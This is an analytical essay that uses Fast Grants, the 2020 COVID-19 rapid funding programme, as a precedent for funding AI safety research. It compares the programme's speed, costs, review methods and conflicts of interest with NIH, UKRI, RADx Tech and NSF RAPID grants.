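# Fast Grants and rapid science funding as a precedent for AI safety

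## How research grants were normally decided before 2020

Fast Grants was a privately funded programme that gave money to scientists working on COVID-19. It opened in April 2020 with an application that was meant to take less than half an hour, and it promised an answer within 48 hours. Writing in 2021 for the venture capital firm a16z, its founders reported that they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants during 2020. A rapid grant is a research grant that a funder decides in days or weeks, based on a short application.

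People who fund AI safety research cite Fast Grants as a precedent. This research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including by making them act as intended. Many of its funders believe that these systems change too fast for an ordinary grant cycle. Fast Grants appeals to them as a recent, concrete example because a few people who admitted they had no experience of such work set up the programme about ten days after having the idea, and leading laboratories accepted its grants.

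Much of the money for AI safety research outside the AI companies comes from private donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and smaller bodies such as the Long-Term Future Fund pool gifts from many people. The AI companies pay for safety research by their own staff, and governments also contribute, including the British government through its AI Security Institute. Many recipients of philanthropic money work alone or in very small groups and often need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project without charitable status.

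The founders of Fast Grants compared their speed with that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's agency for medical research, so any claim about what they achieved depends on how long NIH actually took.

### One application, from plan to money

A hypothetical virologist wants an R01, the standard NIH grant for a project of the scientist's own choosing. She is the principal investigator, meaning she runs the laboratory or research programme and is responsible for its grants. Her likely funder within NIH is the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). New R01 applications are due on 5 February, 5 June and 5 October each year, according to NIAID's *Understand Standard Due Dates & Review Cycles*. She aims for the 5 June 2019 deadline.

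NIAID's 2017 guidance, *Timelines for Applying for a Grant*, advised scientists to start planning at least four months before the deadline and writing at least two months before. Even a simple application, with no animals or human subjects, needed two months or more of dedicated time, plus at least two weeks for colleagues' comments and at least a week for final checks. Scientists had to plan around their university's own deadline, because the university had to sign and submit the application and might want the paperwork weeks or even months before NIH did.

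After the application arrives, NIH's Center for Scientific Review gives it a number, checks the format, and assigns it to a panel of reviewers and to an institute that might fund it. The panel, made up mostly of scientists from outside the government, meets in October or November, four or five months after the deadline. According to a 2013 NIH brochure, at least three members write critiques, reviewers score the project from 1 (best) to 9, and NIH multiplies the average by ten to get a final score between 10 and 90. The virologist sees that score within three days and the written critiques within 30 days, according to NIAID's *Timelines for Assignment, Review, & Funding* as of January 2019.

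At this point, funding depended mostly on the score. NIAID published a payline, a cut-off score within which it funded applications. If her score fell within it and nobody had raised a special concern, a few members of the institute's advisory council could clear her application electronically, about eight weeks before the full council met. For her cycle, those early awards began in November 2019, according to NIAID's *Overview of R01 Process*. Other applicants had to wait for the full council, which met on 27 January 2020, 236 days after the deadline.

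The institute's director decides which applications to fund after the council makes its recommendations. Staff then ask for outstanding paperwork, and NIAID told applicants to expect the formal notice of award six to eight weeks after the council. On that schedule, she would get her money between 9 and 23 March 2020, a little over nine months after she applied and more than a year after she began to plan. Concerns about human subjects or animals could delay the award further, and some winners waited until close to the end of the government's financial year, as long as 20 months after applying.

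March 2020 was also the month of the first US lockdowns. If she had started studying the new coronavirus that month and applied through the same ordinary route, her next deadline would have been 5 June 2020, and the full council would have considered her application in January 2021.

### What the stages protect

Some of this procedure is law. Unless another law provides otherwise, eCFR's *§ 52h.7 What matters must be reviewed for grants?* bars officials from making an award until a peer review group has considered the application and made recommendations on its scientific merit. Under a 2004 Federal Register notice, NIH can make an award only if both the panel and the council recommend it, with limited exceptions. An NIH official who wanted to copy Fast Grants outright would therefore have needed a legal exception. The Fast Grants founders blamed much of the slowness of 2020 on a lack of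 institutional courage, which may be fair to some of the institutions they had in mind. The rules don't require a seven-month wait, however, and the electronic clearance for high-scoring applications shows that the second review could be much shorter.

NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process* says review is meant to be fair and objective. The panel is there to protect scientific quality, and many rules guard applicants against unfair treatment by the panel. Reviewers certify before and after the meeting that they have no conflict of interest. Nobody may judge the same application at both levels of review, and NIH's own grant staff may not serve as reviewers. An applicant can appeal on grounds of bias, conflict of interest, missing expertise or factual error. In 2013 the process took about 20,000 reviewers for about 80,000 applications a year. Applicants wait four or five months before the panel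 meets.

The council includes scientists and members of the public, and it considers whether the work fits the institute's mission and serves the broader public interest. It meets two or three months after the panel and, according to the 2004 notice, agrees with the panel in most cases. For applicants who have to wait for the full meeting, this stage probably improves decisions the least per month of delay, though outsiders can't see how often panels judge more carefully because they know a council will review their decisions.

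To protect public money and research subjects, NIH makes its last checks before an award on financial conflicts of interest, overlap with work that is already funded, and compliance with the rules on human participants, animals and biohazards (NIH, 2026). Most grants run for three to five years, and NIH staff must approve a progress report before releasing each new year's money.

Universities also take part of the grant money and can delay the research. The share that a recipient's university takes for administration is called overhead, as is the share that the body running a fund keeps for the same purpose. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* capped the university's share at 10 per cent, while the Mercatus Center, the research centre at George Mason University that housed the programme, kept under 3 per cent. An ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional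 review board, must also approve any study on people before it starts. Faster funding does not speed up this review. The founders of Fast Grants paid for a number of US drug trials and found that very few took place, typically because these boards and similar university offices were slow to approve them.

Averaging scores also hides disagreement between reviewers. In a webinar that NIH (2026) held in August, deputy director Jon Lorsch compared an application that three reviewers each score at 3 with one that they score at 1, 3 and 6. After discussion, both can end with a final score of 30. A strict payline treats them alike, although one reviewer thought the second project outstanding and another thought it poor. Fast Grants looked for reviewers who thought a project outstanding, and would fund it on the strong support of one or two. About half of NIH's institutes used paylines, but NIH (2025)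 has since told them all to stop under a funding strategy that began with the January 2026 council round.

### Checking the 200 to 600 days

The founders wrote that, according to NIH, a decision on an application typically takes 200 to 600 days. NIAID gave a similar range in December 2020, when its *Timelines & Due Dates* listed 8 to 20 months (about 243 to 608 days) for applications that succeed on the first try. The lower figure had been 5 months in NIAID's 2017 guidance and 6 in *Timelines & Due Dates* as of January 2019. The upper figure was 20 months throughout.

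These figures measure the time to an award, but the founders wrote of the time to a decision. The difference matters because their own headline figure of 48 hours ran from a submitted application to a yes or no, and the money followed some days later. At NIH, a virologist whose score fell inside the payline had a good idea after four or five months that she would be funded. Other applicants had to wait for the council, which met at roughly 200 days, and the unluckiest winners got their money at 600 days.

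An application funded on its first submission typically takes about 7 to 12 months, well short of 600 days. NIAID's *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date* puts the usual time from submission to the start of a project at 10 to 12 months. NIH's *grants process overview* places the award 7 to 10 months after submission, and *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* (Riley, Glasgow and colleagues, 2013) gives 9 to 11 months to funding. As of February 2017, NIAID's median time from written critiques to award was about 100 days, which brings the total to roughly 250 to 280 days when added to the earlier stages. NIAID counted itself among the fastest institutes at NIH, so others presumably took longer.

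But it was unusual for an application to succeed the first time. NIAID tells principal investigators that most of them resubmit and that they should expect to. Riley and colleagues estimated that a revised application could take two years from first submission to award, and no version of the range includes the months spent planning and writing. So although the founders' upper figure is too high for a typical winning application, the process took longer than that for many of the scientists who eventually got funded.

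A formal refusal can take longer than the slowest award. NIH now sends its automated notice to unsuccessful applicants around 14 months after the council meeting, or about 21 months after the application deadline, although most will already have inferred the result from their score. Successful applications also face newer delays. NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’* reported, from internal data, that extra reviews were holding up about 8 per cent of new awards for two to seven weeks at a late administrative step.

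How much the wait matters depends on what would have happened to the work without the grant. A laboratory with other money can begin at once and pay itself back later. NIAID describes one way to do this: a university lets a scientist start spending up to 90 days before the grant's start date, and bears the loss if NIH then cuts or withholds the award. A laboratory with nothing in reserve has to wait or drop the idea. Fast Grants could save a few months for a laboratory that had other money, and might decide whether one without reserves did the work at all.

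### The wartime model

The founders of Fast Grants modelled their pace on the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which President Roosevelt set up in June 1940 to organise civilian research on military technology. Their website quoted the memoir of its chairman, the engineer Vannevar Bush: "Within a week NDRC could review the project." Bush wrote that the director could authorise the project the next day, and work could start once the business office had sent a letter of intent.

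The letter of intent let scientists start research on a promise of funding while the full contract was being completed. NIH's provision for early spending has a similar effect, but the university carries the risk.

The passage is weak evidence because it is one man's recollection of a committee he ran, and it describes what the committee could do, which may reflect its best week rather than an average one. The NDRC also placed contracts for work the armed forces needed, often with people its members already knew, whereas NIH has to be fair to tens of thousands of strangers who propose their own ideas. A funder who knows the field and what it wants can skip much of what NIH does in the first five months of its process.

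Some public agencies had also funded research quickly in more recent years. Riley and colleagues describe how NIH used a two-stage review to cut the time from receipt to funding to five months for the Challenge Grants under the Recovery Act, the US stimulus law of 2009. The US National Science Foundation had a rapid grant of its own. The quickest case in their paper came during the outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, when the Canadian Institutes of Health Research called for proposals, received 18 within two weeks, and reviewed them and approved four within 10 days of submission. But Fast Grants had far more applications to review. It expected a few hundred at most and received 4,000 within a week.

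## April 2020 to January 2022: how Fast Grants chose and paid for projects

Fast Grants began with a five-minute phone call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University (Stiffman, 2023). The first lockdowns had begun, and scientists who wanted to study the coronavirus were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on it. Collison and Cowen both already worried that scientific progress was slowing. They thought the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was reacting too slowly and decided to raise the money themselves.

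The John Templeton Foundation, which became a donor, dated the conversation to early April. Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 16 April that preparation had taken about a week, slightly less than the ten days given in the founders' later essay, and that they had no dedicated funding when they thought of the project (*Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update*, 2020). Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, also named Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, as a co-founder, though press reports from the spring of 2020 credited only Collison and Cowen.

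### The host and the donors

Cowen ran Fast Grants through the Mercatus Center, which already had the charitable status, bank accounts and staff that a new organisation would have needed before it could pay anyone. The industrialists Charles and David Koch had funded the centre to promote free-market ideas. Cowen had chaired it for 22 years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, and in 2018 he had started a programme there called Emergent Ventures with $1 million from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation. The centre's launch announcement, *Mercatus’ Emergent Ventures Launches Fast Grants to Fight COVID-19*, describes Emergent Ventures as a fellowship and grant programme for social entrepreneurs. The programme's staff already made quick grants outside biomedicine, and Fast Grants paid scientists through the same system.

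Emergent Ventures had no panel of biologists and no software for sorting thousands of applications. Stripe's staff wrote the software. Two weeks after the launch, Piper (2020) reported in *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours* that Silvana Konermann, a biochemist at Stanford, led a team of 20 reviewers.

Cowen told Inside Philanthropy that speed came partly from deciding to do it and putting the best people on the job full time. The founders later wrote in an essay for a16z that, after the initial setup, four part-time staff each spent a few hours a week on the programme. The two accounts are consistent if the full-time work lasted only for the launch. Cowen also had unusual freedom to commit his institution, which a programme officer at a large foundation would lack.

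At launch the programme had just over $10 million from ten people, nearly all technology founders and investors or their spouses. Cowen thanked them by name in Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020): Collison and his brother John; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Tobias Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify and his wife, Fiona McKean; Chris and Crystal Sacca; and Yuri and Julia Milner. He told readers that the programme could not yet process small donations. Raising the money from a few wealthy donors presumably also saved time.

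Elon Musk and Jack Dorsey later donated, as did a few institutions, including the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Arnold Ventures and Schmidt Futures. The founders wrote for a16z that several individuals gave seven-figure sums without speaking to them, while relatively few organisations contributed. The founders suspected that institutions found an unproven project too risky to defend.

Donors had no formal part in choosing projects, but they could restrict how their money was used. The Thistledown Foundation, which Lütke and McKean had set up, committed $5 million for Canadian scientists who succeeded in the ordinary competition, and Borthwick counted 23 grants made in partnership with it. Stiffman reported in 2023 that some observers objected more broadly that programmes like this one let a handful of technology billionaires influence which science gets done.

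### From application to payment

Applicants had to be principal investigators at academic institutions, already working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months, and in need of more money to finish it. Scientists outside the United States could apply, but people with projects outside biomedicine had to use the ordinary Emergent Ventures form.

These rules reduced how much the reviewers had to check. A principal investigator already has a laboratory and a university that has vetted and hired her, and someone already working on the virus can start immediately. The founders had also counted on the rules to limit the number of applications, but news of the money spread quickly through university research offices. Kiser (2020) circulated the terms at the University of California, San Francisco, in *Another COVID-19-related Funding Opportunity* on 8 April, a day after the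 launch.

The programme made exceptions. Its public list of recipients includes two non-profit organisations, the Center for Open Science and Addgene, which supplies laboratories with research materials. Reviewers may also have been generous about what counted as existing COVID-19 work. John Bell of the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, who normally develops cancer treatments, told Borthwick that he could not use his cancer funding for the vaccine project that Fast Grants supported.

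Konermann told Piper that the half-hour form might take up to an hour, and that the people busiest with COVID-19 had no time to write grant applications. Fast Grants told applicants that its panel would prefer projects that were cheap and quick to produce results.

The reviewers came from top universities and laboratories, and most were early in their careers. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, a page by one of the later donors, describes them as anonymous. The software assigned applications to them and tracked their scores. Konermann's team held back the first awards for five days so that reviewers could first learn how strong the average application was.

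At least three reviewers read every application that won money. Under a champion rule, Fast Grants backed a project when one or two of them strongly favoured it, even if the others did not. The founders wrote for a16z that they worried much more about missing important work than about looking silly. A grant that led nowhere would cost at most $500,000, while a useful drug or test might save many lives. Konermann told Piper that nobody knew which approach to a new virus would work, so the programme spread its money across many kinds of research in the hope that at least one would help.

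One enthusiastic reviewer can't have been enough to win a grant, however. The first week brought 4,000 applications, and the first $12 million paid for 67 grants. If each application had only one reviewer, and reviewers felt strongly about only one in ten, about 400 applications would still have had an enthusiastic reviewer. Collison told Piper that even the median application was very strong. The panel must have had some further way to choose among the applications its reviewers favored, perhaps by price or average score, but the founders have not explained it. The panel made recommendations, and Cowen made the final decisions.

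Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. Scientists could choose to receive the money themselves or have it sent to their universities. Mercatus paid as soon as the recipient could accept the money, usually within a week, according to The Audacious Project.

Fast Grants were trust-based grants, which let recipients change how they spend the money and require little reporting. Scientists could spend the money on any COVID-19 research. They had to send a monthly update for six months, which could be a one-paragraph email. Whenever they submitted a paper to a journal, they also had to post it on a public preprint server, where others could read it before peer review. Fast Grants placed no other restrictions on intellectual property.

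### How long applicants waited

The founders wrote for a16z that they gave out the first round of grants within 48 hours. Records from April 2020 show that many winners waited longer.

The programme opened on 7 April. On 16 April, Cowen wrote that 40 awards, worth about $7 million, had gone out the day before. Anyone in that group who applied on the opening day had waited about eight days, partly because of the five-day pause. Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician at the University of Toronto, sought money to study COVID-19 in families. According to dates Thistledown gave Borthwick, he applied on 6 April, was approved on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. His application is dated a day before the official launch, so either the form opened early or one of the dates is slightly wrong.

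Other winners waited longer. Cowen counted 67 awards and more than $12 million in Marginal Revolution's *Partial list of gift recipients from Fast Grants, Emergent Ventures, against Covid-19* (2020). Piper gave the same count on 21 April and reported that the programme had stopped taking applications after less than a week because it had committed all its money. The April call eventually produced more than 130 awards, so if the form stayed closed, about half the winners waited at least a week to hear. The form may have reopened for a time, since University of Utah Health's *Fast Grants* (2020) still listed a rolling deadline in May, but that listing may have been out of date.

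These later winners probably waited because the programme was short of money. The reviewers had got through thousands of applications within days, and Piper reported that the team was seeking more donations to fund promising projects it had left out. By the time of Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants update* (2020), the programme had made more than 100 grants, totalling over $18 million. Cowen had also written that it was putting many applicants in touch with other institutions, which he expected to provide more than $5 million.

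The 48-hour figure was therefore the founders' target and an indication of how fast the panel could work, not a reliable record of how long decisions took. Even so, Maguire had his money two weeks after applying, while the hypothetical NIH applicant who did everything right would have waited a little over nine months.

### The July call and the final totals

Fast Grants opened its next call on 12 July 2020 and promised a decision within 14 days. The Audacious Project had described a plan to keep the 48-hour response, so the founders or their reviewers seem to have changed their minds fairly late.

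Fast Grants explained that many of the obvious projects were already under way, and that the science had advanced enough to justify a closer look at applications. The founders later added that reviewers in these rounds often had to examine earlier results. Reviewers had little to check in April because hardly anyone had data on the virus, but by July an applicant might have three months of results, and rival groups might have published theirs. The programme could still approve an urgent project immediately.

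Grants also grew larger after the April call, which made 127 awards totalling $21 million, or about $165,000 each, according to figures Inside Philanthropy reported. Subtracting those awards from the founders' final totals leaves about 133 later grants averaging roughly $220,000. Applicants' chances appear to have improved as well. About 3 per cent of the 4,000 applications from the first week won money. The programme later received about 2,000 more applications and made about 130 more grants, a rate of around 6 per cent, though some of those may have been follow-on grants to earlier winners.

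The published counts do not line up perfectly:

| Date of count | Grants made | Money | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2020 | 40 | about $7 million | Marginal Revolution |
| About 20 April 2020 | 67 | over $12 million | Marginal Revolution |
| Late April 2020 | over 100 | over $18 million | Marginal Revolution |
| June 2020 | 127 | about $21 million | Inside Philanthropy |
| 15 August 2020 | 176 | no figure | Fast Grants |
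| About January 2021 | over 175 | $43 million | John Templeton Foundation |
| June 2021 | over 260 | over $50 million | a16z |

The founders attributed all 260 grants to 2020, but the John Templeton Foundation counted only "over 175" nine months after the launch. The foundation may have copied the August number from the programme's website. In December 2021, George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* reported more than 200 grants totalling more than $54 million. These are all minimum figures, so they can all be true, but there is no complete public list to confirm the count because recipients could choose not to be listed.

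The university also announced nearly $7 million in new donations, mostly from anonymous donors. Nearly $4 million of this went to the University of Washington and the California Institute of Technology for work on a vaccine against all coronaviruses. Unless Mercatus split that money into at least eight grants, at least one grant exceeded the programme's $500,000 ceiling. By then, Fast Grants could look at a team's early results before giving it a large sum, which is closer to how an ordinary foundation works. Stiffman reported that all the money had gone out by January 2022.

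### What the process cost

The founders' totals imply that about 4 per cent of applications won a grant and the average grant was about $190,000. Piper wrote in April that fewer than 1 per cent had succeeded, but her figures of 67 awards from just over 4,000 proposals give about 1.7 per cent.

The founders estimated that each of the 20 reviewers worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That is 400 to 800 hours in total for more than 6,000 applications, or 4 to 8 minutes per application if one person read each. If the estimate covers only the 4,000 applications from the first week, the range is 6 to 12 minutes.

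Konermann told Piper that this was rigorous peer review, only accelerated. It may have been rigorous for the winners. If reviewers spent half their time on the 260 successful applications, each of those got about 45 to 90 minutes in total across three readers, and each of the rest got 2 to 4 minutes. A good biologist can probably tell in 2 to 4 minutes that a project is irrelevant or too slow to help, but she can't check its methods. Reviewers probably rejected most of the unsuccessful applications after a quick judgement about whether the idea was exciting.

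Applicants also lost little time. At half an hour each, 6,000 applications took about 3,000 hours to write, or nearly 12 hours of scientists' time for every grant awarded. If the form took an hour, as Konermann allowed it might, that rises to about 23 hours. An NIH application takes at least two months of dedicated work, and Piper put the success rate at about 20 per cent, which comes to around ten months of scientists' time per grant. Fast Grants funded only about 4 per cent of applications, which is tolerable when the form takes half an hour but would be cruel if it took two months.

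Under the 10 per cent cap on overhead, a university could take about $19,000 from an average grant. Mercatus took under 3 per cent, or less than $1.5 million on $50 million. That figure excludes work that others had done or paid for. Stripe contributed the software, Emergent Ventures had already built the system for making payments, and Piper described the reviewers as volunteers. A new fund that had to pay for all of this would spend more than 3 per cent, especially if it gave away much less than $50 million.

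### Fairness and conflicts of interest

The founders admitted in their a16z essay that they moved quickly by looking for promising projects without trying to make the process perfect or fair. They doubted that more time from reviewers would have changed many decisions. They may be right, but they offered no test of this, such as having new reviewers score a sample of rejected applications. The published rules mention neither written feedback nor an appeal, both of which NIH provides.

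A large fraction of the grants also went to the top 20 institutions, with Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the University of California, San Francisco, among the main recipients. The founders had expected leading scientists to find money easily elsewhere, leaving Fast Grants to support good work at less prestigious places. Unlike NIH reviewers, Fast Grants reviewers did not formally score an applicant's institution.

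Critics of rapid grants expect this result because, as Piper reported, they argue that a reviewer with little time relies on signs such as a well-known name. Edward Mills of McMaster University, who received the largest Fast Grant, praised the programme to Borthwick for investing in people with a history of high productivity. But the best COVID-19 laboratories may have been at those universities, and the founders found that many of these winners had little or no other funding when they applied. The number of applications from each institution would help to separate the two explanations, but the founders did not report it. The Audacious Project described a plan to publicise the July call to women and scientists of colour, but the founders' essay does not report whether that changed who applied or won.

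Hsu, the programme's co-founder, was one of the winners at Berkeley. He appears on the public list as the recipient of a grant to find biological markers for diagnosing COVID-19. Pandemic PACT's database record of the award, *For the discovery of diagnostic and actionable biomarkers of COVID-19*, gives no amount. There were other close ties. Konermann, who led the reviewers, is married to Collison, according to Freethink's *How Arc Institute is bringing science into the century of biology*. She worked at Stanford, one of the main recipients, and her reviewers came from leading universities, as did many of the winners.

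None of this shows that anyone received favourable treatment. Hsu ran a laboratory and may well have deserved a grant. His role in April 2020 is unclear, as is whether he had any say over his own application. Barring everyone with a connection to the programme would have excluded some strong laboratories during an emergency. Cowen, who made the final decisions, was an economist with no laboratory to fund, although he relied on the panel's recommendations.

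Funders usually handle such ties by asking the people involved to step aside and recording that they did. Neither the founders' essay nor Fast Grants' published rules mention conflicts of interest, and there seems to be no other public account of how the programme handled them. It may have had a private rule, but outsiders couldn't check how well it worked because the reviewers are anonymous. Such a rule need not have slowed decisions, because the software that assigned applications could have excluded reviewers from the applicant's university.

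## 2020 to 2021: how public funders sped up in the same emergency

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, opened its first emergency calls for COVID-19 projects two months before Fast Grants. It had rules on conflicts of interest when it began choosing projects in early 2020. *Process review of UKRI's research and innovation response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), which UKRI commissioned from a consultancy, reports that a reviewer with a serious conflict could not be present while colleagues discussed the application. A reviewer with a milder conflict could watch but not take part.

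The panels still ranked their projects within weeks. The winners included the Oxford vaccine team and the RECOVERY trial, which showed that the steroid dexamethasone saved hospital patients' lives. These two grants are evidence that public money, and not only private money like that behind Fast Grants, could move fast in 2020.

### Britain's February calls and the rolling call

On 23 January 2020, Robin Shattock of Imperial College London emailed the head of the Medical Research Council (MRC), the part of UKRI that funds medicine, asking for money for a vaccine. Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues, who worked at the MRC, tell the story in *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* (2021). Four days later, the MRC, the health department and others agreed on a joint call for proposals. The call opened on 4 February, a date chosen partly because the funders had instructions to keep quiet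 around 31 January, the day Britain left the European Union. The launch came 12 days after the email, about as long as the founders of Fast Grants needed. The MRC had a head start because Pearce had already built a rapid scheme for the Ebola and Zika outbreaks.

The call had two deadlines, 13 February for vaccines and treatments and 27 February for tests and other research. The MRC dropped the written reviews it normally collects from outside specialists. Instead, three panel members scored each application, and only 62 of the 270 went to a panel meeting, where each got about ten minutes. The panel chairs agreed on a combined list on 18 March, 34 days after the first deadline and 20 days after the second. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, made the final decision, much as Cowen did at Fast Grants. The funders had planned to spend £20 million but gave about £25 million to 28 projects.

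By then they thought a month was too long. At the end of March they opened a rolling call, with panels that met every week and a target of ten days from submission to decision. By the end of June they had received about 650 applications and made 52 awards worth about £46 million. The average award was nearly £900,000, five or six times the average Fast Grant at 2020 exchange rates.

The ten-day figure, like the 48 hours at Fast Grants, was a target. Staff ran UKRI's early calls through email and spreadsheets, which left no usable record of how long decisions took, so Kolarz and colleagues asked award holders to recall how long they had waited. No award holder from the February calls or the rolling call reported waiting more than ten weeks, but this doesn't show that the funders met their ten-day target.

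The pace put considerable strain on the staff, many of them working from home while looking after family. Reviewers enjoyed the work at first but later tired of it. Chinnery and colleagues also suspected that the short form had encouraged weak applications, and they noticed scientists trying to fit existing projects into the call. The funders backed only 8 to 10 per cent of applications, even though money was not the constraint.

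Collison thought more highly of the applications to Fast Grants, whose narrower entry rules may have attracted better applicants. Its reviewers, who had a few minutes for each application, may also have missed more of the faults.

### Where UKRI was slow

UKRI ran a much larger competition alongside these, the Agile Call, which covered the pandemic's effects on areas from schools to the economy. It received about 4,000 applications, as many as Fast Grants got in its first week, and funded about 13 per cent of them. UKRI promised answers within two weeks and later changed this to six. In the survey, which covered award holders from all of UKRI's COVID-19 calls, over a third had waited more than ten weeks, and the long waits were mostly on the Agile Call.

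Kolarz and colleagues concluded that UKRI had sped up its process without simplifying it much. Most applications still went through outside reviewers, a panel or both. Staff normally approached four or five people to get three reviews, but now they sometimes had to approach 20 or 30, partly because so many specialists had a conflict of interest from applying for the same money. UKRI's main COVID-19 calls received over 6,300 applications in total, more than a third of its usual load for a whole year. Interviewees and staff repeatedly used the words "burnout" and "exhaustion".

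UKRI had by then committed all of its original £50 million and needed permission to move another £177 million from elsewhere in its budget. Its executives approved the request on 23 July 2020, and the Treasury approved £120 million of it 67 days later, on 28 September. Council staff estimated that well over 100 applications that had passed review were held up in the meantime.

Fast Grants had also run short of money, but private funding had an advantage in raising more, because the founders could turn to wealthy donors instead of a finance ministry. It had less of an advantage in choosing projects, since UKRI was quick when it relied on standing panels and slow when it had to find outside reviewers for each proposal.

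### What the British grants produced

UKRI later paid the same consultancy for a second study, *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2023). Of the 289 award holders who could compare their COVID-19 grant with earlier ones, 70 per cent said they had produced results faster, and 44 per cent said significantly faster. Holders of grants from the February calls and the rolling call were among the most likely to say so. About a quarter of respondents named delays before the award or before work started as a major challenge.

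These are the recipients' own judgements, and fewer than half of those invited to the survey replied. Faster decisions may also explain little of the difference. UKRI wanted results within 12 to 18 months, many laboratories could redirect staff they already employed, and everyone involved knew the work was urgent.

The two most famous results came from the February calls. The RECOVERY trial, which showed that dexamethasone reduced COVID-19 deaths, began with £2.1 million. The National Health Service estimated that by March 2021 the drug had saved about 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. The Oxford team received £2.2 million for early vaccine development and trials, and by January 2022 its vaccine accounted for more than 2.5 billion of the 10 billion COVID-19 doses given worldwide. Both teams waited several weeks for a funding decision, and it's hard to argue that a two-day decision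 would have found better projects.

Both also drew on years of slower funding. Sarah Gilbert's group at Oxford had already tested a vaccine of the same design against MERS, a related coronavirus, with government money awarded in 2016. RECOVERY could recruit patients through a research network that already covered the country's hospitals. Other funders soon put far more into the vaccine than the MRC had, so the early grant may have saved weeks, which matter in an epidemic, without deciding whether the vaccine existed.

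UKRI did not keep this pace for its ordinary grants, which usually took about four months or slightly longer in 2021. According to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*, the median time for projects that applicants chose themselves was 195 days in 2025–26, and UKRI hopes to cut it to 90 by about 2030.

### RADx Tech: a quick first look, then two weeks of work

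In April 2020, NIH also built a fast programme, RADx Tech, as part of a $1.5 billion federal initiative to develop COVID-19 tests. A Boston consortium that already coordinated an NIH research network for medical devices ran the programme. In *RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels* (2021), consortium members Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues describe the programme's method, which they call "assess, improve, and then select".

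Eight people read every application, on average within one business day. Four had business and technical experience, two were doctors and two were NIH managers. They could recommend rejection, ask for more information, call in a specialist or send the project forward. NIH acted on their advice an average of nine days after the application arrived.

Projects that passed went into what the programme called a deep dive. For about two weeks, a team of experienced specialists worked with the applicants on the technology and the plan for bringing it to market. The team then presented its findings to a panel of 19, which included the original eight. The applicants did not attend, so that the discussion could be frank. After the panel voted, NIH made the final decision, on average 35 days after submission. By the time of the report, 703 applications had gone through the first review, 138 had reached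 a deep dive and 60, or about 8.5 per cent of applications, had won funding.

Under this design, reviewers spent very little time on most applications and a great deal on the fifth that looked promising. Fast Grants probably divided its attention similarly, but its reviewers didn't try to improve the projects. A COVID-19 test had to satisfy the regulator, work when ordinary people used it, and be practical to manufacture in huge numbers, so spending two weeks finding flaws in a plan for one was probably worth the delay.

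Applicants reported spending an average of 53 hours on the application, compared with half an hour to an hour for Fast Grants. The 53 hours was still well below the 100 to 200 that a comparable NIH small-business grant may require. Some members of the first panel worked more than 40 hours a week for several weeks in a row, far more than Fast Grants asked of its reviewers. Tessier and colleagues found it easy to recruit these reviewers because everyone was anxious to help in the pandemic. A fund in calmer times could not count on the same willingness.

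They calculated that the programme saved a total of between 13 and 24 years of waiting across its 60 projects. The calculation is generous because its upper end compares the NIH's six months to an award with the programme's 35 days to a decision. They had not yet compared the commercial success of these projects with that of projects funded through ordinary review.

### Letting staff decide

The public programme most like Fast Grants began before the pandemic. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science and engineering outside medicine, has offered RAPID grants since 2009 and had a similar scheme from 1990. According to Kolarz and colleagues, a scientist usually contacts NSF first to ask whether an idea is suitable, then submits two to five pages on the research and why it can't wait. NSF's own staff decide, rarely consulting outside reviewers, and can award up to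 $200,000. After a major disaster, such as the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, NSF invites proposals through an open letter.

The NSF did the same for COVID-19, and its spending on RAPID grants rose from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020. In that one year, it gave out roughly twice as much through RAPID as Fast Grants ever did, mostly without outside review. NIH staff could not simply have copied this, because the law required peer review. The difference suggests that rules specific to NIH were part of the obstacle there, and that a few officials can award public money on their own judgement.

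Funders that let staff decide have mostly kept the grants small. The Dutch Research Council capped its fast-track data-collection grants at €50,000, and its staff launched the call and chose the projects within two weeks. The German Research Foundation shortened peer review for its rapid scheme but still found it too slow for an urgent crisis. Fast Grants went further than most of these bodies, awarding up to $500,000 after a very short review. Britain's February calls gave some teams millions, but those decisions involved a panel of two dozen or more scientists.

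### Ethics review

The founders of Fast Grants complained that US ethics boards and similar university offices kept doctors from starting trials, which made a fast grant of little use. Ethics committees in the Netherlands showed that they could work much faster.

In *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (2021), IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, some of whom served on an ethics committee, compared 28 COVID-19 studies with 443 ordinary ones from the same months of 2019. The median time from complete submission to judgement fell from 98 days to 10.5, and the committees' share of it fell from 50 days to 8. Much of the rest was time researchers took to answer questions, and they answered faster too.

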